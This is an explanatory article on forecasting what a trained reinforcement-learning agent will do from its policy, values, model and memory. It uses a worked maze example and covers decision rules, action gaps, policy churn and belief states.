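# Predicting what a reinforcement-learning agent will do from its state, model and value function

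## The parts of a reinforcement-learning agent and the prediction problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to increase later rewards. Supervised learning instead trains a program on examples labelled with the correct answers. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train agents that play backgammon and Go, control robots and drive cars, and in recent years to fine-tune large language models. Its usual mathematical setting, the Markov decision process, came out of operations research in the 1950s.

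People have reason to predict what a trained agent will do once it is in use. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. Passengers and other drivers are safer if they know whether the car will turn left or right, and someone who could see that it was about to run a red light might have time to stop it. An engineer can read every number in the car's program, which may make the car easier to predict than a human driver. How much this access helps depends on which part of the agent the engineer reads and what they are trying to predict.

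### States, actions and rewards

The agent interacts with its environment at time steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. At each step, the agent receives the state $S_t$, a description of the current situation, and selects an action $A_t$. The environment then returns a numerical reward $R_t$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so a robot's motors and sensors are part of the environment too.

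The transition function describes how the environment responds:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \Pr(S_{t+1} = s' \mid S_t = s, A_t = a)$$

This is the chance that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$. The formula uses only the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future (the Markov property). Many agents see only part of their surroundings and must act on an *agent state*, their current observation plus their memory, which may differ from the true state of the environment.

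The agent's objective is to make the total reward large over the long run. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of the return:

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. (Sutton and Barto write $R_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows $A_t$, but only the label differs.) The discount $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, says that it keeps the sum finite when a task has no end and favours rewards that come soon. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent ignores everything beyond the next reward. One can also read the discount as an assumption that the interaction has a chance of $1 - \gamma$ of ending at each step.

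### A junction and two boxes

A small maze can illustrate this with numbers. The agent stands at a junction, J. Going left takes it to room A, whose only exit leads forward into box X, which holds a prize of 10. Going right takes it to room B, whose only exit leads forward into box Y, which holds a prize of 8. The agent collects the prize on entering the box, and the episode ends. No other step earns a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent can see exactly where it is.

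| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Return from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | left | A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| J | right | B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |
| A | forward | X | 10 | 10 |
| B | forward | Y | 8 | 8 |

Going left is better, by a margin that depends on both the discount and the prizes. With two more rooms between A and X, the return from going left drops to 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, still slightly more than the return from going right. With a third extra room it drops to 6.56, and going right is better even though box X still holds the larger prize. If $\gamma = 1$, the agent should go left however long the corridor is. So someone who knows the prizes and the map but not the discount cannot even work out which direction is best.

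### Policy, value and model

Sutton and Barto's opening chapter, *Introduction*, lists four elements of a reinforcement-learning system: a policy, a reward signal, a value function and, in some systems, a model.

The *policy* is the rule by which the agent acts:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(A_t = a \mid S_t = s)$$

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In the maze, an agent that always goes left has $\pi(\text{left} \mid J) = 1$, and one that tosses a coin chooses each direction with probability 0.5. Anything that turns a state into action probabilities counts as a policy, including a lookup table with one row per state, a neural network, or an extensive search that is run again before every move.

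The *value function* comes in two forms. The value of a state is

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

which is the average return from $s$ onward if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The value of an action in a state is

$$Q_\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

which is the average return if the agent takes $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. In the maze, Q(J, left) = 9 and Q(J, right) = 7.2, and this holds for every policy, because after the first step there is nothing left to decide. V(J) does depend on the policy. It is 9 for the agent that always goes left, and halfway between 9 and 7.2, or 8.1, for the coin-tosser.

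Values at neighbouring states constrain each other. For the best possible policy the relation is the Bellman equation, which Murphy gives in this form:

$$Q^*(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a')$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward (here $R(s,a)$, the average reward for taking $a$ in $s$) plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. For going left at J, this is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Most methods for learning values adjust the estimates until the two sides of an equation like this one match.

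The *model* is the agent's own stand-in for the environment:

$$\hat{P}(s', r \mid s, a)$$

The model predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. The hat on its symbol marks it as an approximation, which may be wrong. An agent that stores Q can choose an action without a model. It compares the values of the two actions, 9 and 7.2, and goes left. An agent that stores only V may have learned that room A is worth 10 and room B is worth 8, but it can't use those values to choose a door unless it also has a model, or some other record, of which door leads to which room. An outsider would need the same information to predict the agent's choice from those values.

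Chung and colleagues sort agents by how they use models. *Explicit planning* agents work through possible futures in a model or simulator before acting. MuZero, for example, runs a tree search through a model it has learned. *Implicit planning* agents have neither a learned model nor a planning algorithm, but behave in some ways as if they planned. The standard example is DRC, a recurrent network that performs better when given more computation. *Non-planning* agents also lack a learned model and a planning algorithm, and they don't behave as if they planned. Chung and colleagues represent this group with agents they trained using IMPALA, a popular learning algorithm.

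### Reward is not value

Knowing that an agent gets 10 for entering box X is not enough to predict that it will head for box X. The 10 is a reward, which comes from the environment. At the junction, an agent of this kind consults values, which are estimates it has built up from experience. As Sutton and Barto's *Introduction* puts it, we seek states "of highest value, not highest reward". Reward and value can favour different states even when the estimates are perfect, since a state with a low immediate reward, such as room A, which earns nothing on entry, may lead to states with high rewards.

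They can also differ because the estimates are inaccurate. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Multi-armed Bandits* treats the simplest case, a problem with a single state, several actions and a noisy reward after each. The true value of an action, $q_*(a)$, is its average reward, and $Q_t(a)$ is the agent's estimate of that value at time $t$. Sutton and Barto generated 2,000 random problems with ten actions each and ran an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate. Over 1,000 steps, it found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first samples of the best action gave poor rewards, and it never returned to that action. Its reward levelled off at about 1 per step, when about 1.55 was possible.

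Think about what this does to a forecaster. Somebody who had the true reward distributions, and who assumed that the agent would do whatever paid best, would have ended up wrong in about two-thirds of those problems. Somebody who read off the agent's own estimates would have been right throughout, ties aside. The same thing could happen at the junction. If an unlucky course of training had left the agent with an estimate of 6 for going left, it would go right, and the true figure of 9 would have no influence on the matter. (In the standard version of the maze the training went well, and the estimates equal the true values.)

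Textbooks do not entirely agree on whether the reward belongs to the agent or the environment. Sutton and Barto treat it as external to the agent, even when a circuit inside the robot's body computes it, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. Murphy's first diagram shows the agent computing rewards internally by comparing its state with a goal, but in his formal definition of a Markov decision process the environment computes them. Either convention works for prediction, as long as the forecaster keeps the reward separate from the learned estimate of future reward.

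The distinction matters most when training ends. During training, a learning algorithm uses reward to update the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, so a forecast based on last week's parameters may be out of date. Murphy notes that these updates happen on a slower time scale than the choice of actions. In deployment, as Chung and colleagues set up the problem, the policy is already trained and stays fixed, so new rewards no longer change it. A reward can still affect what the agent does if the agent observes it and carries it in memory, but it then acts through the agent state, like any other information.

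### Three things to predict

Take a trained agent with a fixed policy. "What will it do?" can mean at least three different things.

*The next action.* Given the current state, which action comes out?

$$\Pr(A_t = a \mid S_t = s) = \pi(a \mid s)$$

*The next L actions.* Given the current state and the action that the agent is now taking, which sequence follows?

$$\Pr(A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, \dots, A_{t+L} \mid S_t, A_t)$$

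One prediction problem is to find the chance that an event occurs at least once in the next L steps. Let $g(s,a)$ equal 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise.

$$\Pr\big(g(S_{t+k}, A_{t+k}) = 1 \text{ for some } k \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } L \mid S_t, A_t\big)$$

The second and third formulas come from Chung and colleagues. The second applies to questions such as whether a car will turn left or right in the next minute, and the third to questions such as whether it will run a red light within a minute.

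Anyone who has the whole policy can answer the first question by feeding in the state and reading off the probability of each action. This works even if the policy is a neural network that nobody understands, as long as one can run it. If the policy is random, these probabilities are all that can be known in advance.

The other two are harder. A policy specifies what the agent does in any given state, but not which states the agent will reach. Sutton and Barto's *Introduction* says of the policy that "it alone is sufficient to determine behavior", while Chung and colleagues say that nobody can compute the distribution of future actions directly, even with access to the policy, "because the future states are unknown". Both claims are right, though they can seem to contradict each other.

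The formula makes the gap visible. Murphy writes the probability of a whole trajectory as a product in which policy terms alternate with terms for the environment's response. Adding up over all the states that might come next gives the second prediction task in full:

$$\Pr(a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+L} \mid s_t, a_t) = \sum_{s_{t+1}, \dots, s_{t+L}} \; \prod_{k=1}^{L} P(s_{t+k} \mid s_{t+k-1}, a_{t+k-1})\; \pi(a_{t+k} \mid s_{t+k})$$

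The forecaster knows every factor $\pi$, but the factors $P$ depend on the environment and cannot be worked out from the policy.

The gap is easy to miss in the original maze because the map is so simple that people fill it in without noticing. Suppose instead that the left-hand door at J opens with probability 0.8, and that otherwise the agent stays where it is and has to try again. Going left is now worth about 8.78, still well above 7.2, so the agent's policy does not change. It goes left at J and forward in either room, with certainty. A forecaster who has the full policy can be sure that the agent at J will go left but cannot be sure what it will do next. The next action is "forward" if the door opens and "left" if it does not, and the policy does not include the probability of the door opening. A forecaster who also has that probability can calculate that, over the two steps after the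 first attempt, the agent goes forward into the box with probability 0.8, tries the door once more and then goes forward with probability 0.16, and tries it twice more with probability 0.04. The chance that it is in box X is 0.8 within two steps and 0.96 within three.

The agent's values do not fill the gap either, because a value reduces the whole future to one number, and many futures can give the same number. For example, V = 9 could mean a prize of 10 two steps away or a prize of 9 on the next step. Chung and colleagues consider defining a value function for an event by replacing the reward with $g$. This gives a discounted count of occurrences, which is not a probability because it can exceed 1. If the agent is at J now and still there a step later because the door sticks, "being at J" already scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

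Chung and colleagues point out that with a perfect model of the environment's transition function, one could run the known policy inside the model and compute the exact distribution of future actions and events, without a learned predictor. They set this case aside as impractical in most settings. In their experiments, which used a horizon of five steps, they instead gave a predictor either a rollout of the agent in an imperfect learned model or a record of the agent's inner computations.

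## From action values to an action

At the junction, the agent estimates a value of 9 for going left and 7.2 for going right. Which way it goes also depends on its decision rule, the step that turns values into one action. Two agents with identical values but different rules can behave quite differently.

### Greedy, random-exploration and softmax rules

The greedy rule takes the action with the highest value:

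$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

At J, this always gives left. If two actions tie, a forecaster also has to know how the program breaks the tie. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014), in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, assume an arbitrary but fixed choice. If an agent breaks ties at random, the forecaster can't predict which of the tied actions it will take.

A greedy agent may never discover that another action is better, as happened in Sutton and Barto's ten-action problems. The usual remedy during training is the ε-greedy rule. With probability $\varepsilon$ the agent picks uniformly among all $n$ actions, including the best one, and otherwise it acts greedily. So

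$$\Pr(\text{greedy action}) = 1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two doors, the agent goes left with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. The size of the difference in value doesn't matter, so the probability would still be 0.95 if going right were worth 8.99 or −100.

The softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule, does respond to the size of the difference:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\tau)}$$

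The temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. With two actions, the formula reduces to a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-1.8/\tau})$ for going left at J, where 1.8 is the difference between the action values 9 and 7.2.

| Decision rule at J | Probability of left | Chance that the forecast "left" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
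| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Softmax, τ = 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Temperature has the same units as reward. Multiplying both prizes by 10 doesn't change how the greedy and ε-greedy agents behave, but it raises the softmax agent's probability of going left at $\tau = 5$ from 0.59 to 0.97. To predict a softmax agent's choices, a forecaster therefore needs to know the scale of the rewards as well as the temperature.

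The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the randomness of value-based agents as something designers usually add from outside, through ε-greedy choice or noise. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the randomness belongs to the objective itself. The agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices spread out, and the best policy under that objective is a softmax of its action values, with the weight of the bonus as the temperature. As Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain, training algorithms commonly keep adjusting this temperature to hold the randomness near a target, so last week's temperature may be wrong too. (Agents that search through a model before acting may apply their rule to how often the search visited each action instead of to the values.)

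### Choosing from state values

Recall that an agent that stores only V also needs a model to choose a door. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) gives the greedy choice for this case:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \mid s,a}\big[V(s')\big] \Big]$$

The reward and the average over next states both come from the model, so a bad model can lead the agent to the wrong action even when its state values are right. For example, an agent at J with perfect state values but a model that swaps the doors goes right, toward the smaller prize. A forecaster who used those values with the true map would predict left.

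Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) faced this problem with a simulated bicycle in *Increasing the Action Gap*. They stored action values at the points of a coarse grid and interpolated between them, which needs no model. Computing an action's value between the points from next-state values would have required a full or partial model of the bicycle.

### An actor and its critic

Many agents have a separate policy network for choosing actions. In an actor-critic agent, this network is called the *actor*. It takes the state and outputs action probabilities, or the parameters of a distribution over actions. The *critic* estimates values, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the actor, but only the actor is used to choose actions. Suppose the critic's values at J are 9 for left and 7.2 for right, as before, but the actor gives left a probability of 0.3. The agent will go right 70%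 of the time, but someone forecasting from the critic's values would predict left.

Training pushes the actor and the critic toward agreement but doesn't guarantee it. *SEAR* (2026), a method for agents that commit to several actions at once, trains its actor to match a softmax of the critic's values on average over states drawn from a store of past experience. The actor can still be far off in a state that the store rarely contains. *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the actor's training loss also changes as the critic and the stored data change, so the actor is always fitting a target that has shifted since the last update.

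A third cause is that the actor may be too simple to copy the greedy choice in every state. Farahmand and colleagues fit a policy from a restricted set to the greedy choices of a value estimate, weighting each mistake by how much value it loses. Their fitted policy follows the greedy choice closely where one action is much better and less closely where the actions are nearly equal. With a method like this, disagreement should occur mostly at near-ties. These causes show that disagreement can happen, but not how common it is.

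A forecaster who can run the actor therefore gains nothing from the critic when predicting the next action. A forecaster who has only the critic must infer what training probably did to the actor. Tang and Berseth (2024) reported a possible sign of this asymmetry in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*. Stabilising the actor often improved learning in two actor-critic algorithms, TD3 and SAC, while stabilising the critic helped only slightly. They suggest this is partly because the actor is the network that interacts with the environment.

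### How accurate the forecaster's values must be

When an agent does choose from action values, a forecaster can often predict its next action from the differences between those values, without knowing the values themselves. Adding 100 to both values at J makes them 109 and 107.2 but leaves every probability in the table the same. The greedy comparison is unaffected, and in the softmax formula the factor $e^{100/\tau}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) calls rules that depend only on differences between action values in the same state "advantage-based", and lists greedy, ε-greedy and softmax choice among them. With these rules, a forecaster whose estimates are all too high by the same amount can still predict which door the agent takes, even though they misjudge how well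 it expects to do.

For the greedy rule, one difference matters most. The *action gap* is the highest action value in a state minus the second highest, here 9 − 7.2 = 1.8. Suppose the forecaster's estimate $\hat{Q}$ of each of the agent's action values is off by at most $e$. Let $a^*$ be the agent's greedy action and $b$ any other action. In the worst case the forecaster puts $a^*$ too low by $e$ and $b$ too high by $e$, so

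$$\hat{Q}(s,a^*) - \hat{Q}(s,b) \;\ge\; Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,b) - 2e \;\ge\; \text{gap} - 2e$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $e$ is less than half the gap, so the forecast of the greedy action at J is certain to be correct if both estimates are off by less than 0.9. No larger limit would guarantee this. If the estimate for left is 0.9 too low and the estimate for right is 0.9 too high, both are 8.1. If the errors are 0.95, the estimates are 8.05 for left and 8.15 for right, which reverses their order.

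The bound covers the worst case, so forecasters will often do better than it guarantees. For example, estimates of 15 and 13.2 are each off by 6 but still give the right answer, because the errors are equal and cancel in the difference. How much the errors affect the prediction depends on whether they are shared between actions, which a single figure for average error doesn't show.

Over a whole task, the forecaster will care about the share of states with small gaps. Farahmand and colleagues describe this share, for problems with two actions, by assuming constants $c$ and $\zeta$ such that

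$$\Pr(0 < \text{gap} \le x) \le c\,x^{\zeta}$$

If the same kind of bound holds for the agent's own values, it combines with the half-gap result. A forecaster whose errors never exceed $e$ can miss the greedy action only in states where the gap is at most $2e$. Excluding exact ties, those states make up at most a share $c(2e)^\zeta$ of the total. Halving the error halves this limit if $\zeta = 1$ and cuts it to a quarter if $\zeta = 2$.

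Farahmand and colleagues also note that an agent is more likely to confuse two actions when the gap between their values is small, but that it then loses little by choosing the wrong one. Someone forecasting the agent's action may still lose a lot by guessing wrong. If a car's values for turning left and turning right are about equal, it loses almost nothing by picking either, but a pedestrian who expected the other turn may be badly hurt.

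Designers can widen the gaps. In ordinary value learning, each update moves Q(s,a) toward a target, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Bellemare and colleagues adapt a method called advantage learning, which subtracts from that target a fraction $\beta$ of the action's shortfall, $V(s) - Q(s,a)$, where V(s) is the highest action value in the state. At J, the value of left stays at 9 because its shortfall is zero. The value of right settles where

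$$Q = 7.2 - \beta(9 - Q)$$

which for $\beta = 0.5$ gives 5.4. The gap doubles to 3.6, and the forecaster can now afford errors of up to 1.8 per action. The greedy policy is the same as before. The price is that 5.4 no longer estimates any return the agent would get, since going right still earns 7.2. Bellemare and colleagues put the method into DQN, a well-known deep agent for Atari games, and it scored significantly better than the original on 37 of 60 games and worse on one. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* adds a warning: widening gaps can slow learning when the action that currently looks best is not the truly best one.

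Softmax agents need a different measure of accuracy, because there the forecaster is estimating a probability and the relevant quantity is value error divided by temperature. Hussing and colleagues prove that if two sets of action values differ by at most $e$, the softmax policies built from them at the same temperature satisfy

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \frac{2e}{\tau}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities. They apply this to two training runs of one algorithm, but the proof works just as well for an agent and its forecaster. With errors of up to 0.1 at J and $\tau = 1$, the forecast for left lies between 0.83 and 0.88, against a true 0.86. The trouble comes when the temperature is low and the values are close. If the gap were 0.1 and the temperature 0.05, the same errors could produce any forecast from 0.12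 to nearly 1, when the true probability is 0.88.

### Errors that knowledge removes and randomness that it does not

A forecaster can fail at J because they have the wrong values, the wrong rule or the wrong temperature. All of that is curable. But someone who knows everything about the ε-greedy agent and predicts "left" will still be wrong 5% of the time, and against the softmax agent at $\tau = 5$ they will be wrong 41% of the time. The lowest possible error rate for a single guess is

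$$1 - \max_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

Only access to the agent's random-number generator would get below it.

If the forecaster states probabilities, the two sources of error separate exactly. Score a forecast $p$ by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that occurred. The average score, where lower is better, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[-\ln p(a)] = H(\pi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

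The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures the agent's own randomness, and the divergence measures the forecaster's error. A forecaster who knows both values at J but believes the temperature is 1 when it is really 5 would forecast left at 0.86 and have an average log loss of 0.893. Learning the true temperature would reduce that to 0.677, the lowest average possible. A coin-toss forecast, which uses no knowledge of the agent, scores 0.693, which is only slightly worse than the forecast with the true temperature and better than the one with the wrong temperature.

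A forecaster may also learn little about later use from an agent's random behaviour during training, since operators can set $\varepsilon$ to zero or have the agent take the most probable action instead of sampling. The forecaster needs to know the decision rule in force when the agent acts.

### Policy churn

Everything so far treats the agent's values as fixed, as they are in deployment. While the agent is still learning, the forecaster is working from a snapshot. The half-gap bound also applies to changes since the snapshot, so a greedy forecast from an old snapshot of J stays correct as long as neither value has moved by 0.9. One might expect a change that large to take a while in a well-trained agent.

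Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that it often takes a single update. They studied two value-based deep agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari games. Both agents keep an older copy of their value network, which they use to stabilise training. At moments when the copy was exactly one update behind, Schaul and colleagues fed both networks the same batch of stored game states and counted how often the greedy action differed. For general policies their measure is

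$$W(\pi, \pi' \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)|$$

which for greedy policies is 1 if the choice changed and 0 if it did not.

On average, one update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2. DoubleDQN updates every 16 frames, about a quarter of a second of game time. Schaul and colleagues had also asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

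Most of this change seems unrelated to getting better at the game. On Pong, where the agent's play had stopped improving and was arguably optimal, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with every update. When Schaul and colleagues compared R2D2 policies up to 100 updates apart, the share of changed actions rose quickly and then levelled off, generally between 20% and 60%. A snapshot 100 updates old was therefore not much worse as a guide to the current greedy actions than one 20 updates old. This is consistent with the greedy action switching back and forth in some states and staying the same in others.

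Small action gaps are part of the explanation. When the top actions have nearly equal values, a tiny shift can change which one ranks highest. When Schaul and colleagues trained agents with advantage learning, gaps widened and churn fell substantially. They saw the same pattern in Catch, a toy game small enough to solve exactly, in which a paddle must meet a falling ball. Late in training, most changes occurred in states where the choice didn't affect the outcome, and the critical choices changed less and less often. Redundant actions don't explain the Atari results, though. Many Atari actions have identical effects in a given game, but the switches were not concentrated among them, even when the agent had three copies of every action.

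The kind of approximator matters more. In a lookup table, an update to one state leaves the others unchanged, but a deep network shares its parameters across all states, so an update computed from 32 stored transitions can change the values at J even if none of those transitions involved J. Schaul and colleagues tested this by training DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames and then changing one thing at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the stream of training data, and also when they replaced the shifting learning targets with fixed ones. It dropped sharply only when they froze every layer except the last, which makes the learner a linear function of fixed features. They concluded that churn probably needs both a deep network and noisy updates, though their evidence that it needs both is circumstantial.

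Actor-critic agents may also show churn. In a preliminary test, Schaul and colleagues measured comparable levels in IMPALA, the algorithm behind Chung and colleagues' non-planning agents. The churn fell to zero by the end of the test because the experiment reduced the learning rate to zero.

### Attempts to reduce churn

Tang and Berseth showed in 2024 that churn in values and churn in policies feed each other. A changed critic gives the actor a different direction to move in, a changed actor alters the targets for the critic, and both distort the next update. Their remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For the value network the penalty is

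$$L = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{(s,a) \in B} \big(Q_{\theta_t}(s,a) - Q_{\theta_{t-1}}(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here $B$ is a separate batch of stored experience, and $\theta_{t-1}$ and $\theta_t$ are the network's parameters one update ago and now. The penalty reduces changes in the network's outputs on inputs it isn't currently training on. In DoubleDQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, CHAIN substantially reduced the drift in values and the share of greedy actions that changed, and the agents scored higher. It also reduced policy churn and usually raised scores for PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm also used to train language models.

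This is slightly at odds with an earlier finding by Schaul and colleagues that churn helps agents explore. On many games, DoubleDQN learned well with $\varepsilon = 0$ after a short initial phase, because its greedy policy changed so often that it still tried plenty of actions. When they removed both the random actions and most of the churn from its behaviour, performance often collapsed. The two findings are compatible if agents need only a fraction of the churn they have, as Schaul and colleagues' data suggest. An agent that acted from a copy of its network refreshed 100 to 1,000 times less often kept most of the benefit. Such an agent would be much easier for a forecaster to follow during training, since its policy doesn't change between refreshes.

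Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, studied agents that must keep learning new tasks. They found that churn gets worse as networks lose their ability to learn, and that reducing churn helps preserve that ability. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* addresses the same problem by changing the network's layers rather than its loss function. Churn can also misdirect exploration. In a four-room maze described in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), a PPO agent's value network wrongly raised its estimates for one corner, and the agent explored that corner far too much. Evaluating each policy for longer before replacing it reduced the overestimates.

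A forecaster who has studied one trained agent may want to predict another trained with the same algorithm on the same task, but separate training runs can produce different policies. Hussing and colleagues address this with QED, which trains two critics and raises the softmax temperature in states where their estimates differ. Across 18 continuous-control tasks, QED reduced the divergence between independently trained policies by two orders of magnitude without lowering final performance, though the agents needed somewhat more experience to learn.

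Raising the temperature makes policies from different runs more similar, but it also makes each agent's actions harder to predict. Suppose one run ends with values of 9 and 7.2 at J and another with 8.1 and 8.1. At $\tau = 0.5$, the agents go left with probabilities 0.97 and 0.50. At $\tau = 5$, the probabilities are 0.59 and 0.50, so what a forecaster learns from one run carries over well to the other, but it can predict either agent's next move little or no better than chance. QED lowers the temperature again as its critics come to agree, and the forecaster can then generalize across runs and still predict each agent's next move.

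## The agent's state, from observation to memory

In the maze so far, the agent could see everything that mattered to its choice. Now suppose only one of the boxes holds a prize, worth 10, and the agent can't see into either box. A lamp at the entrance, one step before J, gives a hint by shining green for box X on the left or red for box Y on the right. The lamp goes out as the agent moves on, so J looks the same in every episode.

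Two copies of one trained agent arrive at J and receive the same view. The one that passed a green lamp on the way goes left, and the one that passed a red lamp goes right. A forecaster who has only the view from J can't tell them apart.

Researchers call a problem like this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Different states can look identical to the agent. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) calls this state aliasing and gives it as the reason agents need memory. The formulas in the earlier sections simplify by conditioning the policy on $s$, which, as Murphy explains, assumes the observation completely reveals the environment's state. In the lamp maze, the policy has to be written $\pi(a \mid z)$, where $z$ is the agent's state.

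### One belief update in numbers

The ideal memory for a POMDP is a *belief state*, the probability of each possible state of the environment given everything the agent has observed and done. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the rule for updating it after action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$b'(s') = \kappa\, \Omega(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the probability of each new state, given the old belief $b$ and the action. The factor $\Omega$ is the chance of seeing $o$ in the new state, and $\kappa$ rescales the results so that they add to 1.

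Say the prize is in box X in 60% of episodes, and the lamp shows the right colour 80% of the time. The prize doesn't move, so the sum leaves the starting belief at 0.6. After a green lamp,

$$b'(X) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.48}{0.56} \approx 0.86$$

After a red lamp the same calculation gives 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27. A prize that is certain to be behind a door is worth 9 at J, so after green the agent values left at 7.7 and right at 1.3. After red it values left at 2.5 and right at 6.5. If it is greedy, it goes left after green and right after red.

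Now compare three forecasters. The first has only the view from J. The lamp is green in 56% of episodes, so the best guess is "left", which is wrong 44% of the time. The second can see into the boxes and predicts that the agent will head for the prize. This forecaster is wrong 20% of the time, whenever the lamp misled the agent. The third knows which colour the agent saw and is never wrong, even when the agent walks to an empty box. In symbols, with $S_t$ for the environment's state and $Z_t$ for the agent's,

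$$\Pr(A_t = a \mid S_t, Z_t) = \pi(a \mid Z_t)$$

Once the forecaster has the agent's state, the true location of the prize adds nothing to a forecast of the next action.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) reports a test of this kind on trained networks. The agents moved around grid mazes, saw only the 5 × 5 squares around them and had a recurrent memory. Each had to visit a subgoal before collecting its preferred object. Sometimes the objects swapped places just as the agent reached the subgoal. If the agent could see the swap, it became much less likely to turn back toward where it had last seen its object. If the swap happened out of view, its policy at the next step did not change. A separate network, which saw the whole maze and learned to predict these agents, largely reproduced the pattern, though it overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

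The swap did matter later, because the agents corrected course as they moved. A forecast of several steps therefore requires the environment's state as well as the agent's.

### Memory in trained agents

Computing an exact belief state is slow, and it requires a model of the environment that a learning agent often lacks, as Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, point out. Most agents update some simpler state after each step:

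$$Z_{t+1} = \phi(Z_t, O_{t+1}, A_t)$$

Here $O_{t+1}$ is the new observation and $\phi$ is the agent's update rule. Sinha and Mahajan show that the environment's state and the agent's state, taken as a pair, have the Markov property:

$$\Pr(s', z' \mid s, z, a) = \sum_o P(s', o \mid s, a)\; \mathbf{1}[z' = \phi(z, o, a)]$$

The last factor is 1 if the update rule produces $z'$ and 0 otherwise. One can forecast several steps by running this pair forward, drawing each action from $\pi(a \mid z)$.

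The simplest memory is a window of recent observations, as in DQN. A forecaster can tell exactly what such a memory contains. When an agent that keeps its last four observations reaches J, its memory still includes the lamp if the entrance is three steps back, but not if it is four steps back. An agent trained in the longer maze can rely only on the 60% starting belief, so it values left at 5.4 and right at 3.6, and goes left every time.

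A recurrent network learns its own update rule. Its memory, the hidden state, is a list of unlabeled numbers. Anyone with access can copy those numbers and run the agent from them, but interpreting them is harder. Lambrechts and Bolland (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured how much information the hidden states contained about the correct beliefs. As the networks learned action values, their hidden states carried more information about beliefs that mattered for the task and less about beliefs that didn't. So a forecaster who can't decode the memory might start by assuming that it approximates a belief about whatever affects reward.

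That result is a correlation, but *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes an intervention. The agents had no vision, yet reached their targets in about 95% of attempts in new environments. After one agent reached a target, the researchers copied its memory into a second blind agent and gave the second agent the same journey. The second agent did far better than it did without the copied memory, and usually skipped the first agent's detours. It was blind in both cases, so the improvement came from the memory.

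Some agents keep memory outside the network. *Belief Memory* (2026) treats an external store, which the agent searches using its current observation, as a practical approximation of a belief state. To predict such an agent, one needs the contents of the store and the rule for searching it, since an entry that the search doesn't return can't affect the action. (In a language model, the text in the context window is part of the state too.)

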